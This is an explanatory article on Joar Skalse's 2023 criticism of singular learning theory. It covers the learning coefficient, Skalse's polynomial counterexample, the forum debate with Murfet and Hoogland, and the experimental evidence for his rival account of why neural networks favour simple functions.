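# Joar Skalse's 2023 criticism of singular learning theory

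## What singular learning theory says and what was claimed for it

Joar Skalse is a computer scientist who works on AI safety. In November 2023, as a doctoral student at Oxford, he published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers discuss how to make AI systems behave as intended. Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, including neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same function. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about two decades. Skalse argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they did not see in training. He wrote that the theory's measure of complexity has no necessary connection with the simplicity of the functions a network learns.

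The argument matters for alignment because of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Training data alone don't determine what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. That also depends on its inductive bias, so knowing the bias helps predict what the network will learn. In the comments under the post, Skalse gave the example of goal-directed behaviour, which a model might be more or less likely to acquire depending on its architecture.

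### The generalisation puzzle

Skalse wrote that fitting a 500,000-degree polynomial to 50,000 data points leaves 450,000 degrees of freedom, so by default the result should generalise very poorly. Yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images from MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), classifies new digits well. Adding parameters usually improves the network further, whereas Skalse expected it to make the polynomial worse.

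Some of the network's parameters are redundant, which reduces the number of functions it can express, but there is too little redundancy to explain why it generalises. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly labelled pictures, and the networks fitted the meaningless labels. Skalse described a variant in which the MNIST training images keep their correct labels, the test images get random ones, and a network is trained on both sets at once. The network can often fit both. It can therefore express functions that match the training set perfectly and fail on the test images, yet ordinary training does not find them.

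The polynomial half of the comparison is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that many polynomial regressions show double descent, in which test error rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit every data point, then falls again as higher-degree terms are added. Parameter counts alone therefore do not separate networks from polynomials. Once infinitely many curves fit the data, generalisation depends on which one the fitting procedure selects, which is again a question about inductive bias. Skalse also limited the puzzle to training sets that are small relative to what the model can express, since classical statistics already explains good generalisation when data are unlimited.

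### Singular models and the learning coefficient

SLT describes a learner by its parameters w and its parameter–function map, which assigns each parameter setting the function it computes. A prior gives a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then turns the prior into the posterior, which weights each setting in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the observed data.

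Most textbook theorems assume a regular model, which meets two conditions. No two parameter settings give the same probability distribution, and every infinitesimal change of the parameters changes the distribution. A model that breaks either condition is singular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model settles into a Gaussian around one best setting. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer then at the University of Melbourne and Skalse's main respondent in the comments under the post, later set out the two conditions in an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

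Neural networks easily violate the assumptions of regular statistical models, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function the same. Murfet regards these symmetries as boring, because the architecture guarantees them at every setting of the weights. Others appear only at particular settings. If all the weights leaving a unit are zero, the weights entering it can take any value without changing the network's output. Different solutions to the same problem can therefore differ in their degeneracy, which is how much freedom the weights have to vary without changing the function.

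The learning coefficient λ measures this degeneracy. (Many of the posts use its older name, the real log canonical threshold or RLCT.) Write K(w) for the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds the loss at a nearby solution, and consider the volume of parameter settings around the solution for which K(w) is less than a small threshold t. As t goes to zero, this volume shrinks like

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

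where c is a constant and the multiplicity m is a whole number that sets a slower, logarithmic correction. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly: there are comparatively many ways to be almost exactly right.

Murfet illustrates this with sums of squares. Suppose a model has ten parameters and K(w) = w₁² + … + w₁₀². The settings with K below t fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √t, whose volume is proportional to t^(10/2), so λ = 5. If only eight squares appear in the sum, two parameters can vary without changing K, and λ = 4. In both cases, λ is half the number of parameters that affect K, and m = 1.

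A single parameter contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2 where the loss rises from its minimum as w⁴ rather than w². In what he offered as a rough summary, Skalse said that a ten-parameter model has nine effective dimensions along a valley of constant loss and eight where two valleys meet. For the simplest such crossing, K(w) = w₁²w₂² + w₃² + … + w₁₀², however, λ is 4.5 both at the crossing and along either valley, while m increases from 1 along the valleys to 2 at the crossing.

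### The free energy formula

Watanabe's central result connects these quantities to what a Bayesian learner comes to believe. The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of its posterior probability, up to a normalising constant, so the most probable regions have the lowest free energy. With n examples, and n large, the free energy of a region around a solution is approximately

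nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where L is the solution's average loss on the data. The approximation leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows, and the influence of the prior is among them. Its first term penalises inaccuracy and its second penalises complexity, in the sense of λ.

In a regular model all d parameters count, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The formula becomes nL + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to choose between models. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, gives an example with data from a noisy quadratic curve. A straight line scores 63.09, a quadratic 62.80, a cubic 64.83 and a degree-15 polynomial 87.22. Lower is better, so the quadratic scores best even though the degree-15 polynomial has the smallest loss. These are four separate models, each with one fixed complexity, whereas in a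 singular model λ differs from region to region, and the same trade-off between loss and complexity takes place inside a single model.

Murfet's two solutions illustrate the effect. Suppose the solution with λ = 5 has a loss 0.01 lower per example than the solution with λ = 4. Ignoring the smaller terms, the less accurate solution has the lower free energy as long as log n is greater than 0.01n, which holds up to about 650 examples. After that, the posterior moves to the more accurate solution. SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition. In the limit of infinite data, the posterior always favors the more accurate solution, and λ matters only when solutions are equally accurate.

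A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The Bayes generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction. The learner's expected loss on a fresh example equals the average increase in free energy when n grows by one. The λ log n term in the free energy then grows by about λ/n, so the leading term of the expected error is λ/n if the model can represent the truth exactly. If it can't, there is also an irreducible loss. For a regular model the leading term is d/(2n). In a singular model λ can be much smaller than d/2, and the Bayesian learner then generalises much better than one would expect from the parameter count.

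Skalse agreed in the comments that Watanabe's theorems are true and non-trivial, but disputed the significance others had attached to them for deep learning.

### How the theory reached alignment research

For most of its history, SLT had a small following, mainly in Japan. Murfet told Filan that when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-founder of Timaeus, first asked him whether it could help with alignment, he didn't think so. He reconsidered, and by mid-2023 he had sketched a programme for studying how structure develops in networks, by analogy with developmental biology. Filan recalled that at some point that year, everyone in his field was suddenly talking about SLT.

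The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, held in Berkeley from 19 June to 1 July 2023, brought the two groups together for a week of tutorials and a week of research talks. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, presented the theory as a promising approach to alignment, but said that understanding how networks build up knowledge would not solve alignment on its own. Skalse attended, and for almost six months he intended to write down his objections.

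In October 2023, Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) introduced Timaeus, a research group for SLT and developmental interpretability, in *Announcing Timaeus*. Developmental interpretability uses the theory's quantities to find when and how structure forms in a network during training. The group started with a grant of $142,000 and an agenda that Murfet had set. Its founders said the strongest criticism they knew of was that phase transitions might be too rare in training, or the wrong target for alignment. That criticism did not concern generalisation. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, as he writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had formed a larger nonprofit, now called Resolution. Its founders, in *Resolution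 (fka Sequent)* (2026), treat SLT as one of several research bets.

### The two posts Skalse answered

Many forum readers knew SLT from two expository posts. Jesse Hoogland, who came from physics and later co-founded Timaeus, wrote the earlier one, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), during a training programme for alignment researchers. The usual explanation on the forums was that training settles in broad, flat basins of the loss. Hoogland instead described valleys with level floors, and argued that the singular points of those floors determine how well a network generalises. He wrote that "Complex singularities make for simpler functions that generalize further," and presented complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation as a chain of equivalences.

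The theorems support the two ends of this chain. More degenerate singularities do mean fewer effective parameters, which is roughly what a low λ is, and a low λ does reduce the Bayes generalisation error through the term λ/n. Neither result is about simple functions. Skalse attacked the further assumption that fewer effective parameters make a function simpler, in the everyday sense in which a straight line is simpler than a wiggly curve.

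Hoogland went through ten objections and took three of them seriously. The first was that the Bayes generalisation error is a theoretical quantity, different from the error practitioners measure on a test set. The second was that his presentation had assumed the exact truth is among a network's possible settings, which is never the case for real networks. His biggest worry was that engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, so the relevance of Bayesian inference was unclear. He dismissed the objection that the theorems hold only for unlimited data, on the grounds that a few trillion tokens is closer to infinity than to zero. The list is careful, but none of the ten objections concerns the link between effective parameters and simple functions.

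Liam Carroll, an independent AI safety researcher who had written a master's thesis on SLT, published his post in June 2023 as part of a series distilling the theory. He began with the apparent bias of neural networks towards simple models, cited Zhang and colleagues on the puzzle, and said that SLT can help explain why networks "have the capacity to generalise so well". In his version of Occam's razor, the posterior comes to favour the region with the lower λ when two regions are equally accurate, and "simpler" means only that λ is lower. After deriving the λ/n result, he wrote that this is why neural networks can generalise well, but added "...sort of" on the next line because SGD might not find the regions that the posterior favours. He cited work by Mingard and colleagues, including Skalse, as evidence that SGD roughly does find them.

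Both posts claim less than their titles suggest. In the comments under Skalse's post, Carroll defended his title by saying that hardly anyone had heard of SLT at the time, so it made sense to catch the reader's attention first and explain in detail afterwards. But the stronger reading had spread. Murfet wrote in the same discussion that he had noticed people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere who believed SLT had somehow settled why neural networks in particular generalise well.

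## Skalse's main argument: a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function

The central argument of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is that SLT cannot explain generalisation because it "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". On this argument, understanding how a learner generalises requires understanding its inductive bias, and for a Bayesian learner, the prior over the parameters and the parameter–function map determine that bias.

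The second premise is nearly true by definition. The prior and the map determine how probable each function is before any data arrive, and Bayes' theorem determines how the data change those probabilities. For a network trained by SGD, the premise also requires that training behave roughly like Bayesian sampling, which Skalse believes on empirical grounds. The problems begin with the third premise.

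### Does SLT ignore the map?

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found the third premise puzzling. λ depends on the distribution that generates the data, the prior, and the map from parameters to distributions. Skalse's counterexample uses a complicated map, which is why λ comes out as it does. Forré could not tell whether the complaint was that SLT leaves the map out or that it takes the map into account in an unwelcome way. He added that λ/n is a real result about generalisation for Bayesian learners. He compared λ to the VC dimension, the classical measure of how flexibly a class of functions can label data, except that λ depends on the whole learning problem and describes the average case instead of the worst one.

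Forré is right that the premise is false as worded, at least for the map. The prior matters much less, since any smooth prior that is positive around the solution gives the same λ. But Skalse only needs the weaker claim that Watanabe's theorems cannot distinguish good maps from bad ones, which is true because they hold for every map that meets their technical conditions. The theorems give the rate of learning once λ is known, but someone still has to calculate λ for neural networks. In 2023 few such calculations existed. Murfet listed old results for networks with tanh units, newer bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Aoyagi on deep linear networks, in which every layer is just a matrix multiplication.

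Skalse also called the generalisation theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees only that the learner will do well relative to its own prior. The theorem is stronger than that, since the error falls as λ/n for each fixed truth the model can represent, not just on average over truths drawn from the prior. But λ depends on the truth. The learner is quick on problems where its map makes λ low, and the theorem gives no reason to expect real problems to be of that kind. Another commenter accepted Skalse's description but thought the result was still useful, just as it is useful to know that a photon follows a locally fastest route through a medium, even if that route isn't the simplest.

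### The polynomial example

Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters and the map

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

This learner can express any polynomial of degree four or less. It is given a single data point, (1, 1), which x⁴, x³, x², x and the constant 1 all fit. Intuitively, the constant is the best guess. Skalse said that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the parameters that produce it can move in many directions without changing the function. If so, the learner is biased toward the most complicated of the five.

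Skalse corrected the example twice during the discussion. The data point was originally (0, 0), and the parameters were in the reverse order, with θ₁ as the constant term. A commenter objected that the constant had by far the most freedom in that version, the opposite of what Skalse wanted.

Nobody in the discussion calculated λ by Watanabe's rules. Calculating it here for the corrected example gives a result that does not support Skalse's claim. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, the inputs vary, and the true function is one of the five. Up to constant factors, which don't affect λ, K(w) is then a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. No parameter appears in two coefficients, so λ is the sum of their separate contributions.

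A coefficient whose true value is 1 contributes 1/2 to λ, just as a single squared parameter does. A coefficient whose true value is zero gives a term such as (θ₂θ₃)². The parameter settings that keep this term below t fill an area roughly proportional to t^(1/2) · (−log t). The exponent is still 1/2, and the logarithm only adds to m. Longer products add more powers of the logarithm but do not change the exponent, so λ = 5/2 for all five functions.

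Counting the directions in which a single parameter can change gives the wrong answer because those changes can't all be made together. In the setting for x⁴ where θ₁ = 1 and all other parameters are zero, any one of the other 14 can change alone without affecting the function, but making both θ₂ and θ₃ nonzero does affect it. For both x⁴ and the constant 1, the parameters can vary together in only ten dimensions without changing the function. That leaves five effective dimensions, so both learning coefficients are 5/2.

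The five functions do differ in m, which is 11 for x⁴, 10 for x³, 9 for x², 8 for x and 7 for the constant. A higher m lowers the free energy, so the free energy of x⁴ is 4 log log n lower than that of the constant. This advantage is in the direction Skalse wanted, but it grows more slowly with n than an advantage from any difference in λ would.

The claim also fails if we take his one-point dataset literally. The loss is then (f(1) − 1)², and f(1) rises one for one with θ₁ whatever the other parameters are. All the solutions lie on one smooth surface where λ = 1/2 everywhere, so any preference among the five functions must come from the prior, not from λ. If every parameter is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the constant term, a product of five draws, lands within 0.1 of zero about 60% of the time. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single draw and does so about 8% of the time. So this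 learner probably does favour x⁴ over the constant, as Skalse said.

The example also counts in SLT's favour, because with enough data the learner's ten surplus parameters do not increase the leading term of its Bayes generalisation error. That term is λ/n = 5/(2n), the same as for an ordinary quartic with five free coefficients, and a third of the 15/(2n) for a regular model with 15 parameters. Skalse had expected his learner to generalise worse than a simple model without surplus parameters.

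Skalse thought the same dynamic would occur with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points, but that depends on how one extends the example. If the products keep getting longer in the same way, 500,000 parameters yield only about 1,000 coefficients, which 50,000 points are more than enough to determine. The larger version needs shorter products to produce the same dynamic.

### A two-parameter repair

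A smaller example shows that the underlying claim is still correct. Let f(x) = a³ + bx. This model can express every straight line with exactly one choice of a and b, because every real number has one real cube root. It is singular only because changing a has almost no effect on a³ when a is near zero.

If the true function is x, then a = 0 and b = 1, and K(w) behaves like a⁶ + (b − 1)². The sixth power contributes 1/6 and the square contributes 1/2, so λ = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, then a = 1 and b = 0. The cube has a nonzero slope near a = 1, so each parameter contributes 1/2 and λ = 1. This time the less simple function has the lower λ, and a Bayesian learner with this map has a leading error of 2/(3n) on the sloping line and 1/n on the constant.

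If x is replaced with any other fixed function that isn't constant, however complicated, λ is still 2/3 for that function and 1 for the constant. Cubing the other parameter instead, so that f(x) = a + b³x, swaps the two values, although the model can express exactly the same lines as before. Skalse argued in the comments that it is a type error to describe a function as having a low λ, since the value depends on the learner's architecture.

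Both versions satisfy the conditions of Watanabe's theorems. This proves Skalse's point that those conditions don't imply that a function with a low λ is simple. The examples don't show which kind of map a neural network has.

### What λ measures

Murfet did not dispute the logic. He guessed that Skalse was thinking of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and replied that λ instead measures how much more information it takes to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. If we ignore the logarithm in the volume formula, halving the threshold t divides the volume of good settings by 2^λ, so it takes about λ extra bits to specify a setting with half the error. In the model a³ + bx, that is two-thirds of a bit near the function x and one bit near the constant.

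Murfet agreed that someone could build a learner in which refinement is easy near x² and prohibitively hard near the zero function, even though we would naturally call the zero function simpler. Skalse replied that his example was meant to show exactly this, and that as far as he could tell, they had no technical disagreement.

Skalse and one commenter disagreed about which notion of simplicity matters for deep learning. The commenter argued that if networks learn functions that are simple as measured by λ, and not by Kolmogorov complexity, then SLT is the better theory, whatever we find intuitive. Skalse replied that networks typically do learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, since otherwise they could not generalise well. When pressed on why generalising well requires this, he said he was assuming that the functions behind real-world data are more likely to be simple than complex,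 and that this can't be proved mathematically. He had also been using Kolmogorov complexity loosely, as a stand-in for a good prior, though I don't think his main argument depends on that substitution.

 A low λ need not belong to the functions that occur in real problems, whether or not those functions are simple.

### Is the example pathological?

Carroll thought the polynomial was "quite pathological" and expected a reasonable correlation between λ and Kolmogorov complexity in practice. His evidence was a small network from his own series of posts, in which the posterior put more weight on a one-node solution than on a two-node one. Skalse also called the example "definitely pathological" and thought that a low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this correlation doesn't follow from the mathematics of SLT, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions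 about inductive bias has to assume it.

In an exchange under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland offered a reason for the correlation. He objected that the polynomial's symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas the interesting symmetries of networks are local. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them becomes invisible and can slide along the combined piece, as far as the next joint, without changing the function. A function with fewer visible joints leaves the parameters more freedom of this kind, so simpler functions should be more degenerate.

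His description of the polynomial isn't quite accurate. The settings with θ₂θ₃ = c form a smooth curve when c is not zero and two crossing lines when c is zero, which is why m differs between the candidates. Locality also doesn't favour simple functions by itself. In a³ + bx the extra degeneracy is entirely local, occurring only at a = 0, but it belongs to the less simple function. Hoogland's sliding joint, however, is a fact about ReLU networks in particular, which is the kind of fact the argument needs. Skalse said the claim was probably true of networks but "completely depends on how you parameterise the functions".

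Another commenter sketched a similar argument. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and the learner has four. The spare neuron can copy another's incoming weights and share its output in any proportion, or it can have zero outgoing weights and arbitrary incoming ones. These freedoms lower λ, so the learner does better when the true function needs only three neurons than when it needs all four. Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches our expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that smaller networks better match the process that generates real data. This is a substantive assumption, but the argument does connect λ to a recognisable kind of simplicity, the number of neurons a function requires.

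Hoogland pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, since it depends on the programming language. But changing the language shifts every function's complexity by at most a fixed constant, which matters little for functions that need long programs. He conjectured that something similar holds for λ across model classes. Skalse suspected the conjecture was trivially true as stated, because λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class. Hoogland tentatively suggested a stricter version, in which the function that rescales λ for the comparison must range over all the real numbers.

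### Two questions about generalisation

In the most useful reply, Murfet separated two questions that people treat as one when they discuss the generalisation puzzle. Question (i) is how a model with very many parameters can generalise well at all, given that classical criteria such as the BIC penalise every parameter. Question (ii) is why neural networks in particular generalise well in practice.

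Murfet thought SLT came close to settling question (i), but that it was still necessary to check whether the large-data approximation is appropriate, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether some technical hypotheses hold in realistic cases. The polynomial shows why the answer to question (i) is persuasive, since it has 15 parameters but its error behaves as if it had five. It also shows that this answer settles little about question (ii), because nobody would recommend that polynomial as a learning machine.

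Murfet wrote that any answer to question (ii) must include an ingredient specific to neural networks, and that existing results were far from providing one. Researchers did not know what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was his criticism and that he "could not have described it better". He later edited the post to direct readers to Murfet's comment. He did not find question (i) very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model, and on that view having too many parameters is no longer a meaningful worry.

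Murfet still claimed some progress on question (ii). The Gibbs generalisation error is the expected error of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior, which is closer to what practitioners measure than the error of the Bayesian average. For large n it is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity that SLT defines. Question (ii) then becomes the question of why networks trained on natural data have low L₀, λ and ν. Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the parameter–function map directly would get closer to an answer. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since λ depends on that map.

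Vocabulary contributed to the confusion, as one exchange shows. Murfet defended the claim that neural networks obey Occam's razor by saying that they obey the free energy formula. Skalse asked whether his polynomial would then obey Occam's razor too, and by this definition it does.

### The concession and what followed

Murfet conceded that readers of the expository posts could naturally conclude that SLT had something profound to offer on question (ii), and that the posts arguably did too little to prevent this. To the extent that this misled people, he wrote, it was "doing a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". He said he would talk to Carroll and Hoogland about adding context. For now, he saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, not in explaining the generalisation puzzle.

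In his May 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet called the subject subtle and mentioned Skalse's post by name. He said that the theorems, strictly speaking, concern Bayesian quantities, and that nobody had systematically addressed the gap between those and the test error of a trained network. Filan asked what a low λ implies about things he had cared about before hearing of SLT. Murfet answered modestly that if researchers already know two different solutions to a problem and can estimate λ for each, they can predict which one will have the higher posterior probability, then test whether SGD also tends to find it.

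Hoogland's public statements were less precise. In October 2024 he told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that SLT "answers some questions around generalization", such as why neural networks can generalise as well as they do. That could refer to either of Murfet's questions.

Hoogland (2025) went further in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He asked why networks generalise better than classical theory predicts and replied that "the answer from SLT is degeneracy". This is a fair answer to question (i), because he was replacing the parameter count in the classical formula with λ. But he then offered a deeper answer, that networks find algorithms of low complexity, and described λ as similar to the length of a program. Murfet had distinguished the two in 2023. Hoogland's example was a ReLU neuron that never activates, so its outgoing weights can take any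 value. The example shows that unused parts of a network lower λ, which is a much weaker claim than that λ tracks program length.

He did qualify the claim elsewhere in the talk. He put "solves" in quotation marks when he said that SLT solves generalisation for Bayesian learners on data like their training data, subject to conditions about large samples. He also presented the broader link between geometry and algorithms as a hypothesis. FAR.AI, the AI safety organisation that published the talk, has a page for *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* whose summary omits these qualifications and states that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes".

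The misunderstanding was still around in 2026. At the end of April, under a LessWrong post titled *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader said they thought SLT had already explained why SGD generalises on networks with surplus parameters, because simpler hypotheses take up more of parameter space and λ measures their simplicity. An SLT researcher, apparently Murfet, replied that he did not think SLT explains this. He said the theory provides a framework in which very large Bayesian models need not generalise poorly, but Bayesian learning is not SGD, and showing that generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens. Another commenter argued, much as Skalse had, that SLT shows that the priors of neural networks strongly favour some solutions over others, but not why those priors are good.

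## Skalse's rival explanation: the prior over functions built into a network

Skalse had his own answer to question (ii), why neural networks in particular generalise well in practice. It came from work on generalisation that he did with physicists at Oxford before turning to other alignment problems. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* summarises it as two claims under the heading "The Actual Solution".

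The simplicity claim is about the implicit prior, the distribution over functions that one gets by drawing a network's parameters at random. According to Skalse, the probability of drawing the function f is roughly

P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the complexity of f, ideally the length of the shortest program that computes it. The sampling claim is about training. Among the functions that fit the data, SGD finds each one about as often as someone would by drawing random parameters, not too far from the origin, until a draw happened to fit.

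### How the two claims would explain generalisation

Suppose two functions both fit the training labels, but one takes 20 more bits to describe. The simplicity claim implies that the longer one is about a million (2^20) times less likely to come up at random. Discarding the functions that don't fit the labels leaves this ratio unchanged. The sampling claim then implies that SGD finds the simpler function about a million times as often. If the functions behind real data are mostly simple, the network will usually generalise well, even though it can express far more functions that would generalise badly.

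The bias toward simple functions must also be strong enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability, including the simplest. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the total would grow as 2^(K/2), and nearly every random network would compute a complex function.

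Skalse thought one could repair the SLT explanation by assuming that the parameter–function map favours simple functions and that a low λ usually goes with simplicity. He believed both, but said that with them "the machinery of SLT is no longer needed", because his two claims already give the result. His own account also assumes that real problems have simple solutions, and its simplicity claim is an observation about networks, not a theorem, so how much it explains depends on the experiments.

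### The experiments

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez et al., 2021), which Skalse co-authored, tested the sampling claim. For a range of architectures and datasets, the researchers repeatedly trained networks to zero training error and counted how often SGD arrived at each function. They then estimated how probable the same functions would be under random sampling, using Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks with random weights. The two sets of probabilities correlated well, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability in both. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of a network's inductive bias, though they also described smaller effects of the optimiser.

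One side of this comparison is an approximation, since drawing random weights until they fit a realistic dataset would take far too long. A PAC-Bayes bound provides some indirect support. It guarantees that the test error is at most roughly −ln P(S)/m, where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits all m training examples. Louis (2024) notes that the proof covers only exact Bayesian training. Yet the bound is fairly tight for networks trained in the ordinary way on the standard image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it rises as experimenters randomise more of the labels. That would be surprising if the optimiser contributed much bias.

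These results don't show that simplicity makes networks generalise, because the networks all had nearly the same bias towards simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied this bias. They studied Boolean functions of seven variables, which have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. Their network had ten layers of 40 tanh units. They drew its weights 100 million times from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w, and measured each function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv method compressed its list of 128 outputs. The bias was strong at σ_w = 1. As σ_w rose to 8, the network entered a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakened.

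They then trained the networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance. The σ_w = 1 network generalised well when the target function was simple, the σ_w = 8 network did much worse on the same targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of complex functions. At σ_w = 1, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability, as the simplicity claim requires.

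In the preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the same team also predicted which complexities SGD would favour. They multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how often functions of each complexity fit the training data. The product followed the main trends for both values of σ_w as the target and the amount of data changed, so the experiment also supports the sampling claim.

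The referees disagreed about how much such a small system can show. One called the setting "extremely unrealistic" in the journal's *Peer Review File* and kept that view through the revisions. The authors replied that larger networks behave the same way, and that a network with 2^128 functions available can easily overfit, which is the phenomenon they wanted to explain. Another referee liked the toy problem but asked for a statistical test of the match between predicted and observed distributions, and complained in the next round that it was still missing. The paper also reports results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a different measure of complexity, but a third referee described these as preliminary. The Boolean experiment remains the best evidence that the strength of the simplicity bias affects generalisation, because it changes the bias while keeping the architecture fixed.

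### What gradient descent cannot find

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob rejected the sampling claim as a general rule. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Lucius Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, he gave the example of parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of the input are 1. A short program can compute this rule, and linear algebra recovers the subset from a modest number of examples. Gradient descent struggles because a guess that gets the subset wrong by one bit predicts no better than chance, so there is almost no slope towards the right answer.

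Vaintrob argued that SGD reaches only solutions it can build by small improvements on earlier ones, and that the most compressed solution is often not among them. Bushnaq, whose slides had started the discussion, agreed and called the slides a simplified story. The measurements by Mingard and colleagues can still hold for image datasets and small Boolean problems, but parity shows that their result doesn't extend to every function with a short description.

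In a 2023 comment on Skalse's post, Vaintrob raised the related case of networks that sometimes memorise modular addition even though they can learn the general rule. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so he would expect SGD to find it occasionally. He asked whether SGD finds it much more often than that probability predicts, which is the right test for a claim about frequencies.

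### An upper bound that polynomials also satisfy

The commenter who raised the strongest objection agreed that SLT does not explain why networks have such a strong simplicity bias, but argued that Skalse had not explained it either.

The argument starts from a way to describe functions. Anyone who knows the parameter–function map can work out how probable each function is, then give the probable functions short codewords and the improbable ones long codewords. The codeword for f needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program for f can consist of a description of the map followed by this codeword, so the shortest program is no longer than that:

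K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + c

Here K(map) is the length of the map's description and c is a constant. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + c), which closely resembles Skalse's formula but is only an upper bound. It makes complex functions improbable without guaranteeing that simple ones are probable. It also holds for every map with a short description, including polynomials. Skalse's own 15-parameter learner satisfies it, and probably still favours x⁴ over the constant 1.

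Maps differ in how many simple functions fall far below the bound. The commenter pointed to plots of probability against complexity in which this number varied dramatically between maps. Some simple functions fall far below the bound for networks too, since a feed-forward network has trouble expressing a short program that runs a loop many times. The open question is why networks have fewer such functions than other maps, or why theirs do less harm on real problems.

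Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the coding bound applies to a much wider set of maps. It also applies to their σ_w = 8 network, which generalises poorly. Skalse's account therefore identifies a property that helps networks generalise, and the experiments show that the property matters. But neither explains why a network's parameter–function map has this property, so they only partly answer question (ii).

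### Program length, circuit size and λ

It is also unclear which kind of complexity networks favour. Skalse's formula uses program length (Kolmogorov complexity), but he said the evidence held for many measures without singling one out. For fully connected networks, he expected the true measure to be close to Boolean circuit complexity, the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute the function. Program length and circuit complexity can differ enormously. A program that repeats one step a million times is short, but a circuit without loops has to lay out every step unless there is a shortcut. For this reason, one commenter called Kolmogorov complexity a misleading main example. The Lempel–Ziv measure doesn't settle which kind of complexity matters, because it detects repeated patterns in a list of outputs and depends on the order of the inputs.

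Vaintrob thought that Skalse's account, worked out fully, would lead back to SLT. He described it as "very close to the definition" of λ. The connection is easiest to see in networks with real-valued outputs. The chance of drawing any exact function is usually zero in these networks, so one uses the probability V(t) that random parameters come within some tolerance t of the function. This probability is the volume that defines λ. Skalse's complexity corresponds to the total number of bits, log₂(1/V(t)), at a realistic tolerance, whereas λ is only the rate at which that number rises as the tolerance shrinks. Two functions can have the same λ but very different totals, which matters most when data are scarce.

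In the Boolean experiment, for example, raising σ_w from 1 to 8 changes only the prior over the weights. λ at any given solution stays the same, so it cannot account for the difference in generalisation between the two networks. Skalse's complaint that SLT abstracts away from the prior therefore matters in practice here.

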